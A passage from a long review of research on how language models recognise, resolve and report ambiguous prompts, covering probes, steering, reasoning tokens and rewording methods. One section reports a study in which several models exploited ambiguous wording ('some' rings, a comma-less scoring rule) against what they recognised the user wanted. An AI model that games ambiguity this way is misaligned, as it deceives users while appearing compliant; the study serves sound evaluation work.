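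GPT-4 was told that the pair was ambiguous, shown four solved examples, and asked to write out each reading and the verdict that followed from it. Three crowdworkers checked each of 50 answers, and an answer counted as correct only if a majority found every reading plausible and reached the same verdicts as GPT-4. GPT-4 got 16 of the 50 right. The readings that linguists had written for the dataset passed a similar check 89.7% of the time.

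The 32% measures how often GPT-4 could explain an ambiguity that the prompt had already pointed out, not how often it would notice one. With 50 examples, the true rate of successful explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 46%. The 32% may also be too high, because some models simply repeated the sentence and added the verdict, and the crowdworkers sometimes accepted this although it didn't identify what was ambiguous.

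Liu and colleagues also tested recognition with true-or-false statements about what a sentence could mean. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its answers depended on how the researchers worded the statements. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it marked as true that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. The researchers also examined what text models predicted would follow an ambiguous sentence. FLAN-T5, an older Google model, wrote no correct explanations, but in 81% of cases its predictions fitted both readings better than they fitted a sentence with one noun changed.

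A later test on AmbiEnt shows how unstable recognition rates are. *Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o about ambiguity in 62 ambiguous examples, using two prompts. GPT-4o recognised none of the examples as ambiguous with one prompt and 13 with the other. The same model recognised 80% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions as ambiguous. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from the material, but a recognition rate for one dataset can't be assumed to hold for another.

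Reasoning seems to help models recognize ambiguity. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and found that larger models and models with stronger reasoning were better at detecting and understanding ambiguity. But the models were overconfident when they labelled sentences ambiguous, and some of the meanings they proposed were far-fetched by human standards.

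### Using an ambiguity without being asked about it

A direct question about ambiguity leads the model to look for it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested recognition indirectly, by giving models a reason to find a second reading. In one scenario, a model owned gold rings and was told to keep as many as it could while complying with the user, who asked for "some" rings. Most people would expect more than one, but a model that gave a single ring could argue that it had complied.

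When asked for "some" objects, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, whether it owned ten objects or ten thousand. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. Both models understood the request, since they always chose "more than one" in a separate multiple-choice question about what the user wanted. In its written reasoning for one trial, Llama called "some" an ambiguous term and then picked the smallest quantity it could mean.

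Another scenario used a rule with no comma: a card that is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H earns 10 points, and any other card earns 90. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. If "diamond-shaped and has a white background" is one condition, the H alone is enough and the card earns 10. If "has a white background or has a letter H" is one condition, a 10-point card must also be diamond-shaped, so this one earns 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and claimed 90 points.

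A model that always grouped the words the same way would sometimes profit by accident, so Choi and colleagues repeated each case with the payouts swapped. A fixed grouping would then earn the average of the two payouts. Larger models tended to earn more than that, which means they changed their reading to suit the payout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, but still far from every time. A tax version of the test is harder to interpret because many models treated the lower payment as the one the government would prefer, which left little conflict to exploit.

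Unlike Su and Cardie's experiment, this one shows models finding a second reading that nobody had asked them to look for, and acting on it against what they had identified as the user's wish. But most of the scenarios come from templates, and the researchers supplied the selfish goal, so the results don't show how often a model would exploit an ambiguity in ordinary use. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the models' written reasoning may not accurately describe how they reached their answers. Smaller models trained on reasoning written by the DeepSeek-R1 model mostly did not exploit the loopholes.

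### When a reply counts as silent

Some replies almost flag an ambiguity. "100 is probably even" hedges, but the user may think the model is unsure of its arithmetic. "The parity of 100 is even" repeats the ambiguous word, so it doesn't reveal the ambiguity. "The number 100 is even" is a light flag, but a user who has never thought of the other sense may not notice it.

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models interpret other people's behaviour. Hedges were their main difficulty. They wrote 24 prompts about situations where the evidence supported several interpretations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a date who laughed all evening but didn't suggest meeting again. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once in March 2025, giving 72 responses.

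Only nine responses kept the uncertainty open, meaning that they acknowledged it, did not settle on one interpretation and gave no advice that depended on one. Hedged wording was common, but Yuan and colleagues found 63 responses that used words like "maybe" and "it seems" while presenting a single conclusion. Advice could also commit a response to one interpretation. In a case about an unpaid debt, Gemini's response openly favoured one explanation and then recommended a gentle conversation, which made sense only if the friend had acted innocently.

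The sample is small, and one author coded all the responses without checking whether a second person would agree. The counts are also inconsistent. Advice that presupposed an interpretation appeared in all 24 of Gemini's responses and 23 of GPT-4o's, and hedged wording around a single conclusion appeared in 22 of Claude's. At least 69 responses therefore had one of these patterns, so at most three could have avoided them all. If the breakdown is right, the headline figure understates how often the models settled on one interpretation.

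A much larger study, *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), appears to point the other way. Across 604 ambiguous social episodes, eight models gave mostly neutral explanations, framed as possibilities, with very little high-certainty wording. The two results are compatible, because a reply can be tentative throughout and still offer only one explanation. They differ mainly in what the researchers counted. Counting cautious wording as reporting an ambiguity will give a much higher rate than Yuan and colleagues found.

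Stating an assumption is more useful than hedging, and some newer models state their assumptions more often. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked models for procedures to predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. These procedures work only if certain assumptions about the data hold. The initial set of models named at least one of these assumptions in 13 of 534 responses (2.4%), and a set of newer frontier models did so in 95 of 450 (21%).

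Much of that increase came from one model in one setting. Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 responses about child welfare, while the other frontier models together did so in 25 of 120. In healthcare, all the frontier models combined did so in only 17 of 150, so Opus 5.5 must have named assumptions much less often there. These assumptions were about statistical method, not the meaning of a word, but the results show that how often a model discloses what its answer depends on can vary greatly between similar tasks.

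Weak flags matter more when users take a model's answer as final rather than as a first suggestion, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that they often do. People settle ambiguities for one another all the time, but a listener is more likely to think over or dispute a person's answer than a model's, which comes in polished, confident prose.

### Gaps that appear only in the reasoning

Reasoning tokens show some of what happens before a model replies, and they sometimes mention a problem that the answer leaves out. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with questions that lack a necessary fact. The researchers used a language model to check whether the reasoning recognized that a fact was missing, and compared this with whether the final reply declined to give an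 unsupported answer.

| Model | Reasoning identified the gap | Final reply declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |

About six in ten of the gaps each model identified while reasoning had no effect on its reply. When Gu and colleagues instructed the models to check first whether all the necessary information was there, and to say so if it wasn't, the models acted on more than 90% of the gaps they identified. So the models could report gaps but usually didn't unless asked.

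Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They removed information from solvable problems, for example leaving a question about how fast a bicycle is travelling with no speed given. Five reasoning models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% when the prompt invited questions. In roughly a fifth of the cases where the models failed to ask about a missing fact, they had recognised the need to ask in their reasoning. In one example, a model concluded in its reasoning that "the best approach here is to request more details" and drafted a question, but then replied with a numerical answer.

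The true share may be higher than a fifth, because the judge read only the first ten steps of long reasoning. Huang and colleagues could examine the reasoning of only two of the five models, because the providers of the other three don't return it. Users of those three models couldn't find a warning in the reasoning either.

The researchers also removed the question from some problems, leaving only a statement, for example that a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute. The models failed differently on these problems. When they didn't ask what the user wanted, they invented a goal in their reasoning more than 90% of the time and recognised the need to ask less than 5% of the time. Models that invented a goal had nothing to report, because they had replaced the missing question with their own.

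Training a model to reason may make it less likely to report missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models had a wider gap between answering well and declining to answer when they should, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. They usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning for a long time.

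Together with the Chinese results, this suggests that reasoning may make models better at noticing an ambiguity but worse at reporting it. The comparison is loose, because the tests differ in language, models and type of problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the reasoning models did worse than the 83 human participants. But the people had to click "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable" before they wrote anything, so their task tested recognition, while the models' free replies tested reporting. This may explain some of the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues also count a hedge as a way of declining to answer, so they could count a hedged reply with a single conclusion as a success, whereas Yuan and colleagues would count it as a failure.

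### Which results are about words

Most of these findings concern ambiguities other than words with several senses. Su and Cardie sort the ambiguities in AmbigQA by cause. "Who was the president?" leaves out the year, "Who is Ben Stone?" fits several characters with that name, and "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battle. Only one of their categories concerns language itself, and it combines polysemy with grammar and translation. Their example is "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which may ask for a literal translation or for the flower's name as a cultural symbol. When the models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to shared names more often than people did, and to scope less often.

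AmbiEnt contains more ambiguities of wording. In a sample of 100 ambiguous examples, 20 depended on the meaning of a word, such as "married". At that rate, only about ten of the 50 examples behind GPT-4's 32% would involve word meaning, too few to support a conclusion about ambiguous words. The request for "some" rings also depends on a single word, although "some" has a vague lower limit rather than two separate senses like "parity". The studies of reasoning tokens mainly concern missing facts, and the social study concerns other people's intentions.

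Results about missing facts may not apply to ambiguous words. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is easier to detect than underspecification, because the competing readings are present in the request, while a missing fact is not. If so, models should notice that "parity" is ambiguous more often than they notice that a speed is missing. But a model still has to connect "parity" with both of its senses, which the request doesn't spell out, and the AmbiEnt results show that models can fail to do this even when the ambiguous words are in the prompt.

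A test for ambiguous words can also report too many. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) has a language model label a word as a problem if it has several distinct senses, the context doesn't settle which one applies, and the choice would change the answer. These conditions are sensible, but the examples in the instructions don't follow them. One treats "What is the weather like in Java?" as ambiguous between the island and the programming language, and another treats Mercury's orbital period as ambiguous between the planet and the element. The context settles the meaning in both, since only the island has weather and only the planet has an orbit. "What is the parity of 100?" does meet all three conditions.

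## Why one meaning wins and goes unmentioned

How models process words explains fairly well why a reply uses one meaning of "parity" over the others. It is less clear why the reply doesn't mention the other meanings, and researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations.

### From a word to a vector

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, points out that this number is only an address, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The address leads to a table row containing a vector, which is a list of numbers learned in training. Every occurrence of a token starts from the same row, so "bank" begins with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank".

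Older systems such as word2vec kept one fixed vector for each word. Svozil describes it, following earlier work by Arora and collaborators, as roughly a weighted average of one vector per sense:

v(bank) ≈ p₁ v(bank, finance) + p₂ v(bank, river) + p₃ v(bank, seat)

Each p is the share of the word's uses that have that sense, and the shares add up to 1. A sense that accounts for most of the word's uses in the training text therefore gets most of the weight in the vector.

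Each layer of a transformer updates a token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector near "loan" and another near "river". In most chat models, this information comes only from earlier text. In "What is the parity of 100?", the digits come after "parity", so they can't change the vector for that word. The model has to combine information about the word and the number at later positions. It uses the vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

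### How frequency and context tilt the result

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) measured how frequency affects "may" and "must" in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a guess about where Alex is. For each sense, they averaged the vectors that a model produced for the word in sample sentences. They then checked whether the word's vector in a new sentence was closer to the average for the correct sense, which would happen half the time by chance. The table gives their results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Pythia, an open research model.

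| Sense | Share of the word's uses in English text | GPT-2, sentence alone | Pythia, sentence alone | Pythia, with a context sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may", possibility | 83% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| "may", permission | 17% | 26% | 27% | 90% |
| "must", obligation | 84% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| "must", guess | 16% | 8% | 19% | 93% |

Without context, both models placed most uses of the rare sense with the common one. A helpful context sentence nearly removed the difference.

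The comparison is rough because the sentences with context were not the same as those without. Başar and colleagues also used recordings of mothers talking to small children, where they could add up to five earlier utterances to the same sentence. With this context, GPT-2's accuracy on "must" as a guess rose from 26% to 75%, and Pythia's from 58% to 77%. The recordings also contain an exception to the frequency pattern, since GPT-2 without context was right on only 27% of the uses of "may" for possibility, the word's more common sense, though there were just 16 of them. The frequencies come from studies of other texts, because nobody has counted the senses in the models' own training data.

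A prompt can also override frequency by defining a word. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested this in translation by giving models a new meaning for a familiar word. The models used the new meaning in 75% of responses and the familiar one in 19%. Frequency still mattered, since they used the new meaning in 71% of responses for common words and 79% for rare ones. Only 0.6% of responses used both meanings.

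These findings suggest that a model will tend to read "parity" without context in whichever sense is most frequent in similar text, and that a few words of context can reverse this tendency. They don't show which sense a model will choose for 100, because none of these studies counted the senses of "parity".

### The mixture formula

The probability of an answer depends on how likely each reading is and on how the model answers under it. For a prompt x, an answer a and readings r:

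P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | r, x)

The sum runs over all the readings. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "is the number even?" and 0.3 to "is the count of 1s even?", and makes no mistakes under either. These figures are invented. For the string 100, the number is even and the count of 1s is odd, so:

P(even) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

P(odd) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

If the system always picks the most likely answer, it will reply "even" every time the user asks, and the reading with a probability of 0.3 will never appear in its replies.

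If the system samples answers according to their probabilities, about 30 replies in 100 will be "odd". A user who asks three times has a 34% chance of seeing only "even" (0.7³). A user who sees both answers may well conclude that the model is unreliable, though each answer is correct under one reading. Many systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.1, "odd" would appear about once in 4,800 replies.

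Sampling can't distinguish this model from one that always judges the number but gets it wrong 30% of the time, unless the test includes a string for which both readings give the same answer.

| Model | "Odd" for 100 | "Odd" for 11000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, no mistakes | 30% | 0% |
| One reading, wrong 30% of the time | 30% | 30% |

Defining the word also distinguishes a model with two readings from one that makes mistakes, just as it separates misreading from miscounting. ICE, a method that *What Is a Clarification?* describes, measures the difference by generating several clarified versions of a question and comparing the answers to each with the answers overall. For 100, the answers split 0.7 to 0.3, so the overall uncertainty, measured as entropy, is about 0.88 bits. Once the question specifies a reading, the model with two readings has no uncertainty left, while the model that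 makes mistakes still has all 0.88 bits.

A few early words can determine which meaning a model uses for the rest of its reply. If it writes "100 is an even number" in its reasoning tokens, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues, and the other reading becomes very unlikely. The formula doesn't imply that the model picks a reading before it answers.

### What probes find inside models

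A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property of a text from a model's vectors. If it can separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, the vectors for the two groups differ in some way.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, made 1,529 sentences by varying 40 originals, then asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. For sentences that tested ambiguous words, the models' average accuracy ranged from 27% to 49%, partly because they tended to answer yes even though most of the sentences were clear.

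Probes did much better on 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. From the fifth layer on, they were right at least 90% of the time when they used the vector for the last noun or the final punctuation mark. But all these variants come from one sentence, which is ambiguous with "telescope" or "binoculars" and clear with "dress" or "book", so a probe could succeed by detecting words for things that people look through. Karamolegkou and colleagues also suspect that the models had memorised some of the original sentences, many of which are online.

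Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used a wider range of questions. They trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each, from AmbigQA and a similar collection, SituatedQA. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate. Much of the signal came from very few neurons (here, single numbers in the vector). One neuron was nearly enough in Mistral 7B and in Google's Gemma 7B, and three in Llama 3.1 8B.

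The clear questions in this test were rewrites that added a detail, such as a place, so the probes may have detected the added detail rather than the lack of ambiguity. In a further check, probes that used only those few neurons labelled 89% to 98% of 1,000 mostly unambiguous trivia questions as clear. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because trivia questions often contain a lot of detail too.

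### What steering changes

As Svozil notes, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers try steering, which means changing the vectors while the model runs and observing the effect on its output.

From each collection, Zhang, Duan and colleagues took 500 ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly. They pushed the model's vectors towards those it had produced when it refused to answer an ambiguous question or asked for clarification. The table shows how many of the direct answers turned into refusals or requests for clarification.

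| Model | Collection | Changing only the key neurons | Changing the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (1 neuron) | AmbigQA | 18% | 69% |
| | SituatedQA | 24% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (3 neurons) | AmbigQA | 52% | 63% |
| | SituatedQA | 50% | 93% |
| Gemma 7B (1 neuron) | AmbigQA | 13% | 54% |
| | SituatedQA | 12% | 57% |

Steering the other way turned 56% of Llama's refusals and requests for clarification on AmbigQA into direct answers. These models could therefore respond differently to an ambiguous question without new training.

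It is less certain that the neurons represent ambiguity. The direction came from comparing clear questions with ones the model had declined to answer or had queried, so it may partly represent a tendency to decline. The researchers meant to steer the model only on questions that a probe had labelled ambiguous, and they didn't report how steering affects its replies to clear questions. If steering made the model more likely to decline any question, it could produce the same table.

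In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared ambiguous sentences with clear ones. They used the AmbiEnt dataset to make 907 training pairs and 226 validation pairs, each containing an ambiguous sentence and a version with only one reading. For example, one clear version of "John and Anna are married" adds "to each other". They subtracted the clear sentence's vector from the ambiguous one's and averaged the differences to get a direction for each of four types of ambiguity. One type, ambiguous words, accounted for 244 of the training pairs.

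They then steered seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, while asking each whether a sentence was ambiguous, and measured log P(Yes) − log P(No). Steering changed this difference more for ambiguous sentences than for their clear versions, most of all in the lower-middle layers, but the effect was weak.

One of their examples shows that a model can mention more ambiguities without being more accurate. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a model correctly answered 1935 and called the question unambiguous. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965. It still chose 1935, but lowered its confidence from 5 to 4.

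Nikas and colleagues warn that the representations they found may not be specific to ambiguity, because they didn't compare them with representations of uncertainty or difficulty. In their main application, they fine-tuned models while favouring changes along the ambiguity directions. On AmbigQA, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.54 to 0.09. The same method with random directions reduced it to 0.14, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the ambiguity directions.

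### Similar vectors, different predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that similar vectors for two senses of a word don't necessarily mean that a model has confused them. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B on pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. They tested each model on at least 156 pairs with unrelated senses and 86 in which a word had gained a newer sense.

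The two vectors for a word were furthest apart in the middle layers, then moved closer together. In Qwen2.5 32B, the median cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, went from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. But the models' predictions for the next word kept diverging and differed most near the last layer. When the researchers moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. With early-layer vectors, 23% to 41% matched.

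The late-layer result is partly inevitable, because few layers remain that could change the prediction. Some of the measured distance may also be unrelated to meaning. One of the sentences begins "The bank of the river", and these models read only earlier text, so "river" can't have influenced the vector for "bank". The difference between that vector and its partner must come from the words before "bank".

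Scott and colleagues wrote the sentences to make each meaning clear, so the study doesn't show what happens when the context doesn't indicate which meaning of "parity" is intended. It does show that similar late-layer vectors are poor evidence that a model has merged two meanings.

### Does training reward direct answers?

Developers train chat models partly on replies that people rate highly. Su and Cardie suggest in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models learn to hide an ambiguity when mentioning it doesn't earn a high rating. They offer this as an explanation for why models recognise more ambiguities than they report, but they didn't test it.

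In an earlier, related study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations and had models write one speaker's next message at each point. In English lessons, 3.8% of the teachers' messages contained a clarifying question, compared with 0.6% of GPT-3.5's. In emotional support conversations, 3.1% of the human supporters' messages contained one, and none of GPT-3.5's did.

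They also compared two versions of Mistral, one trained to imitate sample replies and one that had also been through preference training, which favours the replies people prefer. The second version's choices of when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge what someone had said matched people's less closely. But both versions asked clarifying questions in under 1% of messages, and the margins of error were wide. This supports the idea that preference training makes models worse at judging when to ask, more than the idea that it makes them ask less.

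Models ask for clarification more often when they are rewarded for it. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a model trained with such a reward, which asked for clarification on 49% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked about 29% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Training can therefore change how often a model asks, but that doesn't prove that ordinary training causes models to leave ambiguity unmentioned. A direct test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether the people rating replies rewarded those that pointed out ambiguity.

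### Does the prompt leave room for a flag?

A model that obeys an instruction such as "answer with only the integer" cannot flag the ambiguity. Suppose that, when free to write anything, a model would flag the ambiguity in 20% of replies, answer "even" in 56% and answer "odd" in 24%. If a one-word limit removes the flags and leaves the other two replies in the same proportion, the model answers "even" 70% of the time and "odd" 30%, as in the earlier example, and users who would have seen a warning no longer do.

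Limits on answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* could write as much as they liked and still almost never asked for clarification. Instructions do have some influence, since the models that Huang and colleagues tested on incomplete mathematics problems asked questions about twice as often when the prompt invited them. But none of these studies gave models the same ambiguous questions with and without a one-word limit and counted how often they mentioned the ambiguity, so we can only guess how much such limits make models less likely to mention it.

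### Does the model know only one sense?

A model can't flag a meaning it hasn't learned. *What Is a Clarification?* defines a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model gives a non-negligible probability to at least two correct answers. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but it isn't ambiguous for a model that has learned about only the later film.

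The researchers built a method called CircleClar to estimate M(x). It asks the model several times for every plausible answer, then has it write a clarified question for each one. The model answers each clarified question repeatedly, and CircleClar keeps only the answers the model gives reliably. The researchers tested four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.5. Larger models could reach more of the correct answers to AmbigQA questions, but even the strongest fell well short of reaching them all. Most existing ambiguity detection methods did little better than chance at identifying which questions were ambiguous for a particular model.

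Missing knowledge therefore explains some of the silence on factual questions. We don't know how much, because the researchers didn't test whether models flag ambiguity more often when M(x) is larger. M(x) also leaves out readings that a model recognises and could mention but can't answer.

Missing knowledge is a weak explanation for why a model gives only one meaning of "parity". GPT-5.2 gave the right answer for all 30 strings of up to four bits when the task was to count the 1s, and it would be surprising if it couldn't tell that one hundred is even. When the question specifies the meaning, the model can very probably give both answers for 100, odd as a bit string and even as a number.

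A model may be able to answer under a reading that it would not arrive at from the word alone. *What Is a Clarification?* acknowledges that CircleClar can miss answers that a model would give to a specific question but leaves out when listing possibilities. In the mixture formula, P(a | r, x) would be high for the missing reading while P(r | x) was close to zero. Such a model would know both senses of "parity" but use only one when it answered. Asking it to list what "parity" could mean in the prompt, before asking for an answer, would help show whether this happens, but none of these studies has done this with "parity".

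## Rewording the prompt

A user who knows that "parity" has several senses can reword the question so that only one fits. The answer may then change because the model had been using a different sense. Someone testing which sense a model is using can instead paraphrase the question, keeping every sense possible, to see whether the answer stays the same.

### Four wordings of one question

Suppose a model answers "even" to "What is the parity of 100?" The table shows what it would mean if the next answer were "odd".

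| Next prompt | Readings left open | What the answer "odd" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the parity of 100?" (again) | number, count of 1s | The answers vary even when the wording doesn't |
| "Tell me the parity of 100." | number, count of 1s | Either the same variation, or the new wording has tipped the model towards the other reading |
| "Is one hundred an even or an odd number?" | number | The model has made a mistake |
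| "Is the number of 1s in the string 100 even or odd?" | count of 1s | The model is right, and its first answer was probably about the number |

If the answer to the question about the string is still "even", the model has either miscounted or ignored the new wording.

Repeating the original prompt before trying others shows how much the answers vary without any rewording. Deng and colleagues noted that GPT-4 produced a different output each time they asked it whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. A model that answers "even" 70% of the time and "odd" 30% will give different answers to two identical prompts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one changed answer after a paraphrase is weak evidence that the paraphrase had an effect. To detect a drop in the share of "even" from 70% to 50%, a tester would need about 93 answers to each wording, with the usual 5% significance level and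 80% power.

Each prompt should also start a new conversation. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with slightly reworded questions over several turns of the same conversation. Accuracy fell by 15.7% on average for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a set of mathematics questions and by about 3% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test. Simple follow-up prompts had similar effects, so the drop may come from asking again rather than from the new words.

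A paraphrase of an ambiguous question can easily lose one of its meanings. Most readers would take "Is 100 even or odd?" to be about the number, so it is a poor paraphrase of the parity question. Replacing an ambiguous word with a synonym usually picks one of its senses. *What Makes a Good Query?* used GPT-4o to write paraphrases and kept those with a similarity score of at least 0.85, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase preserves every reading. The safest paraphrase keeps the ambiguous word and changes only the words around it.

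### Rephrase and Respond

In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that GPT-4 did badly on questions such as whether a famous person was born in an even month, although it could recall the dates. They suggested that the model needed to reason step by step. Deng and colleagues suspected that it had misinterpreted the question, because its explanations sometimes classified a month as even or odd by its number of days. Its answers about days could be just as confused. In one reply, it described 4 August 1961, Barack Obama's birthday, as "an even date but an odd day". "Odd day" can't refer to the day of the year, which was the 216th. It could refer to the day of the week, since the date was a Friday, the fifth day if the week starts on Monday.

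The Rephrase and Respond method has the model reword the question before answering. In the one-step version, the user puts the question in quotation marks and adds "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." In the two-step version, the user first asks for a fuller rewording that keeps all the original information. The user then gives the model both questions and asks it to use its answer to the reworded question to answer the original. The two steps can use different models.

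Allen-Zhu and Li had not released their data, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 list 105 famous people with their birth dates. They added tasks from existing collections and tested GPT-4 in October 2023. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with the one-step version.

| Task | Original question | Rephrase and Respond |
|---|---|---|
| Born on an even day? | 54.3% | 93.3% |
| Born in an even month? | 58.1% | 84.0% |
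| Born in an even year? | 57.1% | 89.5% |
| Which of two people is older? | 98.4% | 100% |
| Common-sense questions | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| Working out a date | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 52.1% | 99.1% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 21.4% | 86.8% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.6% | 99.1% |

The average rose from 65% to 90%. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 13B, a small open model, gained less from rewording their own questions, and both did slightly worse on the sports task.

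Deng and colleagues also tested whether one model's rewordings could help another. Vicuna got 58.1% of the even-day questions right with its own rewordings and 61.9% with GPT-4's. For even months, the figures were 56.2% and 61.0%. These gains amount to only four and five more correct answers out of 105. Vicuna also scored higher with GPT-4's rewordings on the three other tasks for which they report both figures. GPT-4's rewordings generally made the intended meaning clear, so Vicuna's remaining errors probably had other causes.

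These results are dated, since newer models replaced GPT-4 long ago and none of the other studies described here repeated the birthday questions on a current model. *Clarify Ambiguous Information*, part of the documentation for the programming library Instructor, still teaches the method, with code for GPT-5 nano and the question of whether Ed Sheeran was born in an odd month. Models that generate reasoning tokens often restate a question and recall the relevant facts without being told to, so they probably benefit less from the method.

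### Did the rewording fix a misunderstanding?

The gains are large, but misunderstanding explains only part of them. The question "Was this person born in an even year?" has no obvious second reading, yet GPT-4 rose from 57% to 90% on it, much as it did on the questions about days and months.

GPT-4's score on months is almost exactly what a misreading would produce, but the match is probably a coincidence. A model that always judged months by their number of days would be right only from January to July, where the two readings agree, so it would score 58% if birthdays were spread evenly over the year. GPT-4 did about as badly on days and years, where that misreading can't apply, and all three scores are within the range that guessing would often produce on 105 questions.

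The sample replies about even days suggest another cause of wrong answers, which is giving the verdict before the date. Deng and colleagues print 18 of GPT-4's replies, covering the original question and both versions of the method. Eight of the nine replies that gave the date first were right, compared with three of the nine that began with "yes" or "no". One reply said that Kanye West was not born on an even day, then gave his birthday as 8 June, "which is an even day". It interpreted the question correctly but gave its verdict too early.

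All six printed replies to the original questions began with a verdict, while most replies to the reworded questions began with the date. The researchers chose these examples to show successes and failures, so the counts aren't error rates, but they suggest that rewording helped partly by delaying the verdict. This is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li had proposed. In two of the examples, GPT-4 still answered wrongly when the reworded question was plainly about the "day of the month". In one of those it gave the date before the verdict, so delaying the verdict didn't always help.

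Repetition may also account for some of the gain. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating a prompt verbatim improves the answers of models that aren't using reasoning. If "What is the parity of 100?" is repeated, the vector for the second "parity" can reflect the digits, because they appeared in the first copy. The two-step method also gives the model the question twice, in different words. To separate the effects of rewording and repetition, a tester could compare a reworded question with an exact repetition and require a one-word answer to both.

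### The choice hidden in a rewording

When a model rewords an ambiguous question, the new wording can keep only one of the meanings without any sign that another was dropped. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword "Was Abraham Lincoln born in an even month?", it produced a question about "a month with an even number of days". Lincoln was born in February 1809. February is the second month and had 28 days that year, so the answer is yes under both readings, and a test that marked only the answer would not reveal the change. Mother Teresa was born in August, which is the eighth month but has 31 days, so the same rewording would turn the correct "yes" into "no".

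In the one-step version, the reply includes the rewording, so an attentive user can see which reading the model chose. Deng and colleagues list this among the method's advantages. In the two-step version, the software can pass the rewording from one prompt to the next without displaying it. The user then gets a confident answer without seeing which question the model answered.

The accuracy figures don't measure this risk, because the researchers marked every answer against the meaning they had in mind. That is reasonable for even months, since nearly everyone means the month's place in the calendar. Users may not agree as widely on the meaning of "What is the parity of 100?" As an invented example, suppose that 60% of users mean the parity of the number itself and 40% mean the parity of its count of 1s. A model uses the first meaning in 70% of its replies and makes no mistakes apart from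 misreading the question. After it starts rewording questions, it always uses the first meaning.

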